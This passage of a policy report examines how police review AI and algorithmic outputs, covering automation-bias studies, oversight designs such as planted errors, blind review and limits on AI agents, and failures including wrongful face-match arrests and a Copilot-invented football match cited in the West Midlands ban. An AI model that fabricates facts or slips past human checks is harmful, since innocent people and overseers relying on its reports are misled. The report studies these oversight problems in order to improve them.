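At the higher setting, reviewers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from algorithm C as from A or D, even though all four algorithms performed similarly on their own. A police force that compares only the algorithms' error rates before buying would miss this. But each figure in the table comes from only three pairs of faces, so one pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

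The stricter setting is still better overall. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. With a threshold that lets through one in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these acceptance rates would confirm about 88 of them. With a threshold that lets through one in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers would confirm about two. The stricter threshold therefore removes 990 false matches, and reviewers then remove about eight more. However, reviewers are more likely to confirm a false match that passes the stricter threshold, because the resemblance fools more of them too.

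In the study's figures, detection fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, and the share of errors accepted more than doubled. The discussion section describes detection as falling by more than half, which these figures do not support.

The volunteer reviewers also recognised only 67% of the true matches. In the formula for screening passengers, good reviewers raised the odds that an alert was right 18-fold. These volunteers would have raised them about eightfold at the lower setting and threefold at the higher one.

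The experiment is a limited guide to how well police would do. Police often work with blurred camera images and lists of candidates, which would probably make the task harder, but trained examiners would probably do better than volunteers. The volunteers also never saw a score or verdict from the software, so their errors reflect how hard the faces were to tell apart. In real use, automation bias could add more errors.

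### London's live trials

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the ten trials in which the Metropolitan Police scanned passers-by for people on a watchlist. Police staff judged whether each match was credible before officers stopped anyone.

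Staff rejected 16 of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could assess. Officers lost four of the remaining people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Eight of those stopped had been correctly matched to someone on the watchlist, and 14 had not. If all 16 rejected matches were false, the police had accepted at least 14 of 30 false matches, or nearly half. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening, in which staff treated a match as a reason to stop someone unless they saw a good reason not to.

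This is probably the closest evidence to real police use, but the numbers are tiny and the software dates from 2018 and 2019. A stop also doesn't prove that the officer believed the match. Asking for identification takes only a minute or two, so an officer might stop someone to settle a doubt. The Metropolitan Police preferred to count errors as a share of all the faces scanned, which gives a far lower rate. That rate reflects how often the cameras raise a false alert and doesn't measure how well staff checked the alerts.

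### Cadets and hotline workers

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer for themselves.

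The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are based on all of these trials, including ones in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets rejected right advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. Some of these people may have been sure of their first answer rather than distrustful of the software.

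The cadets had received training in decision-making and in the use of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest cautiously that this helped, but the comparison cannot confirm it because West Point also selects its students. The cadets answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. A difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice questions are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022, whereas the cadets took it in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

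De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how people respond to wrong outputs in real work, at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the system to calculate some scores from faulty data. Staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, even when the score triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which they could refuse only with a supervisor's approval.

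The hotline workers could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. The fault often made the system count entries in those records as zero, so a worker who opened the file could see what the score had missed. However, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the errors were not randomly assigned. The study shows that experienced staff can catch mistakes, but child protection differs too much from police work for its error rates to apply there.

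### Why the results differ

| Reviewers | What they saw first | Time | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers checking faces (Edakoth and colleagues) | Two faces, without the software's verdict | No limit | 8.5% to 21% |
| Police in London (Fussey and Murray) | The software's match | Until the person walked away | Nearly half, if all rejected matches were false |
| Young members of the public (Kahn and colleagues) | An aircraft, then the advice | Seconds | About 18% |
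| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | An aircraft, then the advice | Seconds | About 8% |

The most plausible explanation for much of the variation is that some reviewers have evidence of their own and others do not. The hotline workers had the call and the file, and the cadets had their view of the aircraft. The police in London had the same watchlist photograph and camera image that the software had already compared. An analyst who receives a translation from a language she does not know has nothing to compare it with, so she is likely to catch only errors that make the text absurd.

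The kind of question the system answers also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns tasks with an answer that people could in principle find, such as a medical diagnosis. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern predictions of what someone will do. If this pattern holds in policing, officers will tend to trust face matches and translations too much, but will follow some risk scores and disregard others.

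Reliable software makes people less watchful. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct number-plate matches has little reason to look closely at the next one. Time pressure and complicated tasks also increase over-reliance, while expecting to justify decisions publicly reduces it. Decisions in a survey experiment don't send anyone to prison, so participants could be either more careless or more willing to reject the software's output than they would be at work.

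Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers design and describe their studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of AI support for analysis and decisions. It found evidence both for and against automation bias, even among studies where the software played a similar role. Many of the studies described the task poorly, left out its practical context or did not test the people who would use the system. A police force may therefore learn little about its own analysts from a study of students sorting invented loan applications.

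### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It divides the overseer's work into noticing a problem and acting on it. To notice a problem, overseers must have the relevant information, spot it among everything else on the screen and interpret it correctly. To act, they need the skill and authority to intervene, and an intervention that works in the time available.

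The framework comes from expert discussion and four trial applications, none of them in policing, so it is not proof that oversight designed this way works. It is still useful for judging remedies, because a remedy helps only if it fixes the part of oversight that is failing. For example, more time does not help an officer who lacks the necessary information, and better information does not help an officer who is not allowed to reject the result.

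### Explanations

Suppliers often present explanations as the answer to automation bias, and users want them. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed twelve investigators at one British law-enforcement agency about a planned system for a type of crime that the paper does not name. The investigators wanted summaries of the reasons for each output, and some wanted a confidence score. One preferred a system that indicates when its output is uncertain. The investigators also expected to validate the output themselves. These preferences, which the researchers recorded in notes, do not show that investigators would catch more errors with the features they asked for.

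The Dutch experiment gives little reason to expect explanations to help. They had no clear effect on trust, although Selten and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might reveal a small one. More trust would not necessarily have been an improvement, since an explanation can persuade people to follow a wrong recommendation. The studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed also conflict. Some found that showing evidence against a recommendation made users feel better informed and think for longer, while another found that it only added mental effort.

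Some explanations make an output sound reasonable without giving officers a way to check it. The explanation "Robbers often flee by motorway" repeated what the Dutch officers already knew, and they could not use it to check whether these robbers would. By contrast, a link from a translated sentence to the original recording would let an interpreter check the translation. An investigator in Nowack and colleagues' study described something similar, a short summary with a few key elements to go back to and review. No study discussed here has tested such links with police, but the links at least give the reviewer evidence that does not depend on the software's explanation.

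A confidence score needs testing before anyone relies on it. If the system marks 200 translations as 90% certain, about 180 of them should be correct. If only 120 are, the score will mislead officers who pay attention to it.

### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the software's answer cannot have copied it. Research on face matching offers some support for keeping the two judgements separate. P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, combined ratings that people and algorithms had made independently. Combining one trained examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings. People and software make partly different mistakes, so each can correct the other as long as neither has influenced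 the other first.

All participants in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment made their own judgement before seeing the advice, and some still switched to wrong answers. Because no group saw the advice first, the experiment cannot show how much judging first protected them from wrong advice. Judging first may also have a drawback, since both groups often rejected correct advice. People may defend an answer once they have committed to it, and a detective who has recorded a theory in the case file may be especially reluctant to give it up.

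It is also hard to make an examiner's judgement fully independent of the software. If the software sends only matches, the examiner knows that it has matched every pair that arrives. The police would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected, and hide the scores until the examiner has answered.

The method hardly works for a large archive, because no analyst can form a view of 60,000 messages before the system ranks them. She could first read 200 at random to learn how the group talks, but if only one message in a thousand matters, a sample of that size will usually contain no important messages.

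### A second examiner who does not know the first result

Forensic science shows why a second examiner should not know what the first one decided. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror and two colleagues tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. They gave each examiner a pair of prints he had judged a match years earlier, but told him it was the pair from a notorious mistaken identification. Only one stood by his earlier decision. Five people are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that other people's conclusions can change an expert's judgement.

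Hiding the first result removes this influence, but the two examiners will still find the same faces hard. Suppose reviewers accept 21% of false matches, as the volunteers did at the higher setting. If every pair were equally hard, two independent reviewers would both accept 4.4% of the false matches. If instead half of the false pairs fool 2% of reviewers and the other half fool 40%, the average is still 21%, but two independent reviewers would both accept 8%. The estimate that the second check under the EU's AI Act would let through one error in twenty-five instead of one in five is therefore a best case.

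Requiring two reviewers to agree also means losing more true matches. If each independently recognised 67% of true matches, as the volunteers did, both would confirm only about 45%. A police force could send disagreements to a third examiner instead of dropping them, or give the second reviewer different evidence, such as the suspect's phone location on the day. Different evidence is probably more useful than repeating the same comparison, because its errors have different causes.

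Adding a second person can also make the first less careful. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring and found a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. Each examiner should therefore have to record a conclusion, with reasons, before learning the other's.

### Planted errors

The software and the people who check it both miss some of their targets, but a police force can measure the people's performance directly. A supervisor puts a false match or a wrong translation in an analyst's queue and records whether the analyst rejects it. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags.

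A test with only a few planted errors is of little use for judging one analyst. If she wrongly accepts two out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half. If she accepts ten out of 50, the likely range narrows to roughly 10% to 33%. A unit can pool all its analysts' results to learn how well its review works long before it has enough data to judge any one of them.

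The method works best for errors of commission. To test for errors of omission, the supervisor would have to hide a relevant message among those the software ranked low and see whether anyone finds it. In most units nobody reads those messages, so the test would tell the unit little it didn't already know.

Planted errors may also keep staff alert, because staff then see mistakes more often. But analysts may learn to recognise the fakes, particularly if they always contain the same kind of mistake. A planted record must never reach a real case file, so the system has to withdraw it as soon as the analyst decides. And if managers use the results to punish people, analysts will reject anything doubtful, including true alerts.

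Somebody also has to read the results and be able to act on them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people examine many outputs together and change the system or the way staff use it. If planted errors show that half of a unit's analysts accept wrong matches from one algorithm, no individual analyst can fix that, so the force needs someone who can retrain staff, change the threshold or stop using the product.

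### Time for each case

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marks on student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer where they had learned the AI was weak.

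Police could take the same approach, but reviewers who concentrate on known weaknesses will miss new kinds of error, and this risk matters more in policing than in an examination hall. Reviewers should therefore also check some outputs at random. Checking only borderline scores would also miss some of the worst mistakes, such as a match between two people who look almost identical, because these come with high scores.

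None of these studies compared reviewers who had different amounts of time for the same task, so they can't be used to set a minimum review time. The volunteers who compared faces had no time limit, and most finished their twelve pairs within ten minutes, but they still accepted a fifth of the hardest false matches. A rule that every alert must stay on the screen for two minutes would mostly make reviewers wait. More time helps when reviewers can use it to find something out, for instance by opening the original chat or calling an interpreter.

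Workload targets can make analysts rush even when they are allowed plenty of time for each alert. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets may reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If accepting a match takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, a tired analyst will accept more matches at the end of a shift. A unit could require reasons for both decisions, at least for alerts that may lead to a search or an arrest. People are also bad at watching for rare errors for long stretches, so rotation and breaks may help more than extra minutes per alert.

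### The power to refuse

Checking is pointless if the reviewer cannot reject the result. Faas and colleagues discuss four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, the motivation to do the job properly and control over one's own actions. An exhausted officer lacks that control even if her contract gives her full authority.

The hotline study is the best evidence that people use the power to refuse when they have it, and that needing a supervisor's approval need not deter them. Requiring approval may work less well in a force whose supervisors have recently spent millions on the software. Organisations also differ in how much freedom they allow staff to depart from a system. According to research that Selten and colleagues cite, Dutch police treated a system for predicting crime as a "helping hand", while German officers could less easily depart from a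 similar one.

More freedom to refuse also makes selective adherence easier. A detective may use it to reject a wrong face match, or to reject correct information that clears the man he suspects. If detectives recorded their reasons for refusing, a supervisor could compare them with what later turned out to be true. The supervisor might then find that one detective's refusals are right half the time and another's nearly always, which a count of refusals would not show.

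This matters even more if the system learns from its users. Nowack and colleagues propose that investigators correct biased or unfair outputs and that developers retrain the software on the corrections. If investigators mostly correct what contradicts their expectations, retraining will build those expectations into the software. Its outputs will then match their expectations more often, and they will have even less reason to doubt it. To prevent this, developers could retrain only on corrections that somebody has checked against later evidence.

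### When an AI agent takes many steps

In the examples so far, a person has looked at one output at a time. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An investigator might give it the courier's phone number and ask who supplies him. The agent searches the police databases, translates his messages, picks out three contacts, looks up their cars and travel, and drafts a report. By the time the investigator reads the report, the agent has taken perhaps twenty steps.

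Small error rates add up over such a chain. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all twenty steps are right in only about 67% of runs. Errors often won't be independent, because each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose the agent attributes a phone to the wrong Andrei at step three. From then on it collects accurate facts about the wrong man, such as his address, car and flights. A reviewer who checks those facts against the databases will find them all correct.

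Omissions also multiply. When a system ranks messages, the low-ranked ones stay in a list that somebody could open, but when an agent follows three contacts and ignores a fourth, its report may contain no sign of the fourth. A fluent report also contains a theory of the case, and the Dutch experiment suggests that officers who share that theory will trust the report more readily.

Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several models or agents work together, because their interactions can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret. They suggest that people may also need to build limits into such systems before use. For a police agent, these could include a list of databases it may search, a cap on the number of people it may look up, and no ability to alter records or contact anyone. This is a proposal from experts in human oversight, who offer no measurements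 of how well people supervise agents.

Requiring approval for every step would bring back the problem of too many alerts, because an investigator who has to click "allow" twenty times will soon stop reading what she allows. It makes more sense to pause the agent for approval where an error would spread furthest or do most harm. One such point is when it attributes a phone or an account to a particular person. Another is when it is about to extend the search to someone new, which would be a further interference with that person's rights under the German Constitutional Court's reasoning. A person should also approve anything sent outside the police, such as a request to a bank.

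At each of these points the investigator needs the evidence for that decision, including what the agent looked at and set aside. A log of all the agent's searches would make this possible, but someone has to summarise its several hundred entries for her. If another AI system writes that summary, she should open some of the original records herself, because otherwise she would be checking one system's work only through another's account of it.

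Gaube and colleagues warn that people who hand work to AI get less practice and can lose the expertise they need to oversee it. A detective who has spent years reading seized messages may notice that "furniture" is an odd word for this group to use, but a recruit who has only read an AI agent's reports might not. Police forces could have staff work some cases by hand, which would preserve the skill and provide a comparison with the agent's results, but would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

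## What has gone wrong when the human check failed?

Experiments can show how often people accept a wrong output, but in police work these mistakes affect real people, who may be jailed as a result. The mistakes usually become public because a campaigner, journalist, lawyer or member of parliament discovers them. Well-documented cases from work against gangs come from London and the Dutch city of Roermond. Other cases come from ordinary policing with face recognition and generative AI, which investigators of organised crime also use.

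### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the London riots of 2011 to track people it linked to gangs. According to SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018), each of the 32 London boroughs ran its own matrix. The entries recorded names, dates of birth, home addresses and whether someone was a prolific firearms offender or carried a knife. A formula converted offences and police intelligence into a score, which placed each person in a red, amber or green band. The matrix was a points system in a database, not AI, but it ranked named people as newer risk-scoring software does. In October 2017 it listed 3,806 people, according to Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018).

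Borough officers decided whom to add to the Gangs Matrix, and headquarters should have made sure that they all applied the same standard. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, found no effective central governance, oversight or audit of the data for several years. The guidance did not make up for this, because it confused the people who had to use it, according to OnLondon's *Met Police slammed for multiple and serious failures*. An officer who doubted whether a name belonged on the list had no clear rule to apply.

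The ICO also found that the Met failed to distinguish perpetrators from victims, according to IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*. This mistake is easy to make with gang intelligence because a boy whom a gang robs or stabs appears in the same reports as his attackers. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people they had taken off the Matrix, so the police kept monitoring them even after intelligence showed that they were no longer active in a gang.

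Young black men and boys made up more than three quarters of the Gangs Matrix, and The Independent reports that the breaches also affected children and vulnerable people. Most of those listed were in the low-risk band, and ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix* explains that the ICO therefore considered the use of their data excessive. The Met also shared the data too widely with other organisations. In January 2017 an employee of Newham council in east London emailed an unredacted list of 203 people to 44 recipients, and photographs of it later reached gang members. Some of the people listed became victims of violence that year. The ICO fined the council £145,000 but could not establish that the leak had caused the violence.

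The ICO began investigating the Met in October 2017, after Amnesty International raised concerns. Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws* reports that the resulting enforcement notice gave the Met six months to comply. The ICO accepted that the Gangs Matrix database had a valid purpose. Verdict reports that the ICO ordered the Met to separate victims from suspects, erase people who did not meet the criteria and improve its guidance. The Met removed 374 people, about a tenth of the 2017 total, and the ICO accepted that it had complied.

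The regulator's review had corrected many individual entries, but it took a lawsuit to make the Met redesign the system that produced them. In November 2022, to settle a legal challenge by Liberty, the Met conceded that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully and infringed the right to private life. It removed more than 1,000 low-risk people from the Matrix, and in February 2024 it replaced the Matrix with a tool called the Violence Harm Assessment.

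### Number plates in Roermond

Roermond, near the German border, has a large outlet shopping centre that attracts travelling groups of shoplifters and pickpockets. The Dutch police call such crime "mobile banditry". Their Sensing project, which began in 2019, used cameras and other sensors to record cars in and around the city. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) describes how software compared each car with a profile and gave it points for matching features, such as the country of its number plate. A high score alerted officers, who could then stop the car.

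The officers on the road were the human check. They could confirm that the camera had read a Romanian number plate correctly, but that would not have revealed the fault Amnesty International found in the profile. The profile gave higher scores to people from Eastern Europe in an attempt to single out Roma.

Even a true statistic about gangs would not have helped most of these drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 cars enter the city in a day and 200 of them have Romanian plates. Five cars carry thieves, and four of those have Romanian plates. A car with Romanian plates would then be about 200 times as likely to carry thieves as any other car, but 196 of the 200 Romanian cars would still carry innocent people.

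Amnesty International reports that the police presented Sensing as a neutral system based on objective crime data. Such data can be accurate but one-sided, because they describe only the thieves the police caught. The police made this worse by defining the problem as theft by foreign groups, according to Amnesty International, so a Dutch gang that drove from city to city to shoplift would not have counted.

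Amnesty International called on the police to end the project. It considers the unequal suspicion harmful in itself, whether or not officers arrested anyone wrongly. Police could repeatedly stop a family from Romania that visits the shops every month, though they might see each short roadside stop as a small inconvenience.

### Three arrests after a face match

The best-documented errors in face recognition come from the United States and involve ordinary crime. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a poor-quality still from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) that the document sent to detectives warned in capital letters that the match was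 only an investigative lead and not probable cause, the factual basis American police need for an arrest.

The detectives should have looked for evidence of another kind, such as where Williams had been that day. Instead they put his photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security consultant who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the video the still came from. She picked Williams. In January 2020 the police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During the interview he held the picture from the shop next to his face, and a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. The prosecutor dropped the case, and Detroit later settled his lawsuit.

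Five years later New York police made a similar mistake. In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. The police searched for him with face recognition and put one of the candidates, Trevis Williams, in a photo line-up. The woman identified him. According to the New York Times, she had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall, whereas Williams is 6 feet 2 inches and was about 70 pounds heavier. Location data from his phone put him about 12 miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail after his arrest in April, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

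Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after a detective accepted a mistaken face recognition match. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to withdraw money from banks, and the software suggested Lipps. The North Dakota news site InForum reported in March 2026 that the detective had compared the bank's pictures with her driving licence and social media photographs. He wrote in a court document that her face, build and hair matched. Officers arrested her in July 2025. Her lawyer eventually obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee, over 1,000 miles away, at the time of the fraud. The authorities released her on Christmas Eve and dropped the charges, but she had already lost her home.

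In each of these cases, people treated a lead as an identification because someone had agreed with the software. That agreement was weak evidence, because the software searches a very large number of photographs for whoever looks most like the person in the picture, so any innocent person it picks is probably a lookalike. A witness who sees the lookalike next to five other people tends to choose the lookalike, and a detective who compares the two pictures tends to approve the match.

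A witness's identification is weaker evidence when software found the suspect by his face than when police found him through a tip-off. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a witness picks the real offender 80% of the time when his photograph is in the line-up. An innocent suspect found through a tip-off probably looks no more like the offender than anyone else in the line-up, so the witness might pick him 10% of the time. A positive identification then raises the odds of guilt eightfold (0.8 ÷ 0.1). An innocent suspect found by software is likely to resemble the offender, so the witness might pick him 60% of the time, and the same identification raises the odds by only a third (0.8 ÷ 0.6). A prosecutor who reads only that "the witness identified him" cannot tell which case applies.

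Evidence unrelated to anyone's face could have cleared all three people. The New York police already had the woman's description of the man's height. Obtaining the bank records and phone data would have required some effort, but taken much less than five months.

### A football match that never took place

Generative AI contributed to a different kind of failure at West Midlands Police. Birmingham city council barred Maccabi Tel Aviv's travelling fans from the club's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. According to the home secretary's account in Hansard's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026), part of the official record of parliament, the council acted on the advice of its safety advisory group, which had followed a recommendation from the police.

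The police gave the group a written report for its meeting on 24 October. One sentence stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match, and West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the affair for the home secretary. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), he reports that a member of the force told the inspectors that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

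Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report. The other seven concern disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham | No such match took place |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with Paris |
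| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans had targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
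| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven claims about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse than the evidence did. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction. This supports Cooke's preliminary view that confirmation bias influenced the police's assessment. An officer who already expected trouble from these fans had little reason to question a claim that they had caused it before.

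Several people should have caught the errors. The force has an intelligence structure to validate such material, but some of the report never went through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. The commander who planned the operation wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The claims about Amsterdam were also hard to trace. An officer had taken handwritten notes of a video meeting with the Dutch police, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes, so nobody could compare the later claims with them.

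The advisory group could also have served as a check. Its chair had asked for information robust enough for the group to rely on. But Cooke found that the police had presented their case so forcefully that the members had little choice but to accept it. The members could question the senior officers, but they could not tell an invented match from a real one just by reading about it, and nobody checked whether it had taken place.

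The invented match became the best-known error, although the police had not mentioned it to the group before the original ban. The group first advised excluding the fans on 16 October, and Cooke found that the spoken briefings of 7 and 16 October contained few of the later mistakes. The match appeared in the report for 24 October, when the group reconsidered its advice after public criticism. Henrys writes in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* that the hallucination helped the police justify the ban, which fits the 24 October meeting better than the first decision. Cooke nevertheless thinks that the commanders would already have had the inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation.

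Copilot may also have contributed more than one invented match. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, refers to confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee does not specify which claims or the date of the query. A commander's letter of 10 October already contained several of the errors. Copilot could have influenced the original recommendation if the query came before that letter, but a later query could only have strengthened a view that officers already held.

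Senior officers then repeated the false claims to the advisory group and to members of parliament. The force also based its main messages to the media on the report. At each stage the claims gained authority from the rank of the person who repeated them, although nobody had obtained new evidence. Accounts of the error also contain mistakes. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* describes the invented match as a disorderly one between Maccabi and Aston Villa, but the sentence that Cooke quotes names West Ham and mentions no disorder.

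Fans who wanted to attend could not, and many Jewish residents of Birmingham told the committee they felt badly let down. They complained partly that the police had not consulted them before the decision, a failure for which AI was not responsible. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. The danger was also real, since the police had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". An accurate report might have led the group to the same advice, but with more weight on the threat to the fans than on the threat from them.

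Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told both Cooke and the committee that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* reports that he and an assistant chief constable had blamed a Google search. Guildford later wrote to the committee to apologise and correct his evidence, naming Copilot as the source. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* notes that the correction came weeks after his first denials. He retired in January 2026, two days after Cooke's findings were published. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, opened its own investigation that month. In August, the IOPC (2026) said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It has not announced any findings against them.

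### Two investigations in Derbyshire

Two further British cases, each involving a different Derbyshire detective, are still only allegations. The first became public in June 2026. According to Irish Legal News' *England*, which relies partly on unnamed sources, a detective allegedly used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to give the statements as much impact as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. He had investigated several rapes and other crimes.

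In this case, the detective himself was responsible for checking the chatbot's text. If the allegations are true, the chatbot wrote what he asked for and did not mislead him. A rule that a human must approve every AI draft would not have prevented this, because he would have approved it. The next check was the prosecutor, who could have discovered a distortion only by going back to the recorded interviews or the original statements, and a well-written summary gives a busy prosecutor less reason to do that.

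A man may be in prison because a file exaggerated the evidence against him, and a woman whose account was true may have to go through new proceedings because a detective embellished it. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, is contacting defence lawyers and courts about the cases but has not disclosed how many convictions it is reviewing. Derbyshire Police are investigating the detective on suspicion of offences including perverting the course of justice, and have taken him off frontline duties. In late August 2026, Thorne wrote that the investigation was continuing and that there were no charges.

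The second investigation concerns a detective's alleged use of Copilot for decisions. The IOPC (2026) says the detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal data. Derbyshire Police referred the case to the IOPC on 23 June after an internal review. According to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026), the officer is a senior detective and the IOPC launched its investigation in August. The IOPC has notified the officer that they are under investigation for alleged gross misconduct, which can lead to dismissal, and has not announced a finding.

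HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία* relays a Financial Times report, based on an unnamed source, that the allegations concern decision logs. Detectives use these logs to record why they took each step, and the defence may be able to examine them. If Copilot wrote the reasons, they would be plausible but might not be the detective's actual reasons. A supervisor could read every entry and find it sensible, but would have to question the detective or see what he or she had typed into Copilot to learn whether the detective had exercised any judgement.

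Derbyshire Police had permitted Copilot since May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. That condition is hard to reconcile with the permitted uses, because most of what a detective would want to summarise is operational. This suggests that the force relied on individual users to enforce a rule that was awkward to follow, though it does not excuse what the officer allegedly did. An internal review eventually found the problem, but if the allegations prove correct, it may have taken more than a year, since the IOPC is examining use from May 2025 to June 2026.

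Alex Murray, who heads PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, has told several forces to stop using AI to draft court statements and similar documents. Thorne supports the pause and distinguishes between reading an output and checking it. Someone who reads a draft and finds it reasonable has only established that it is plausible, and generative AI is good at producing plausible text. Checking the draft means comparing each important claim with the original evidence.

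### How the checks failed

These cases involve four main kinds of failure, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Clearest example | What would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked | Years without a central audit of the Gangs Matrix | Regular samples of entries, compared with the original intelligence |
| Someone checked in name only | A line-up in Detroit for a consultant who had not witnessed the theft | A rule that the police must find evidence unrelated to the face |
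| The person checking saw only the system's output | The advisory group in Birmingham, which received a finished report | A source for every claim, with access to the original |
| People repeated an error up the chain of command | West Midlands officers' statements to the group and to parliament | A fresh check by each senior officer before passing the claim on |

The line between a check in name only and a check of the output alone is not always clear. The Fargo detective made a real effort to find more photographs of Lipps, but they only showed the same face again. More training in face comparison might have made him more careful, although Lipps may have looked enough like the woman in the bank to convince a trained examiner too. Calling Lipps's own bank would have been a better use of his time.

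More approvals would also have achieved little in West Midlands, because the top of the force had already approved the report. Each additional signature may even have made the next reader less suspicious. Marking the sentence about West Ham as an unverified Copilot answer would have been more useful. Once an officer copied the claim into a police report without that mark, readers could not tell it apart from information the Dutch police had supplied.

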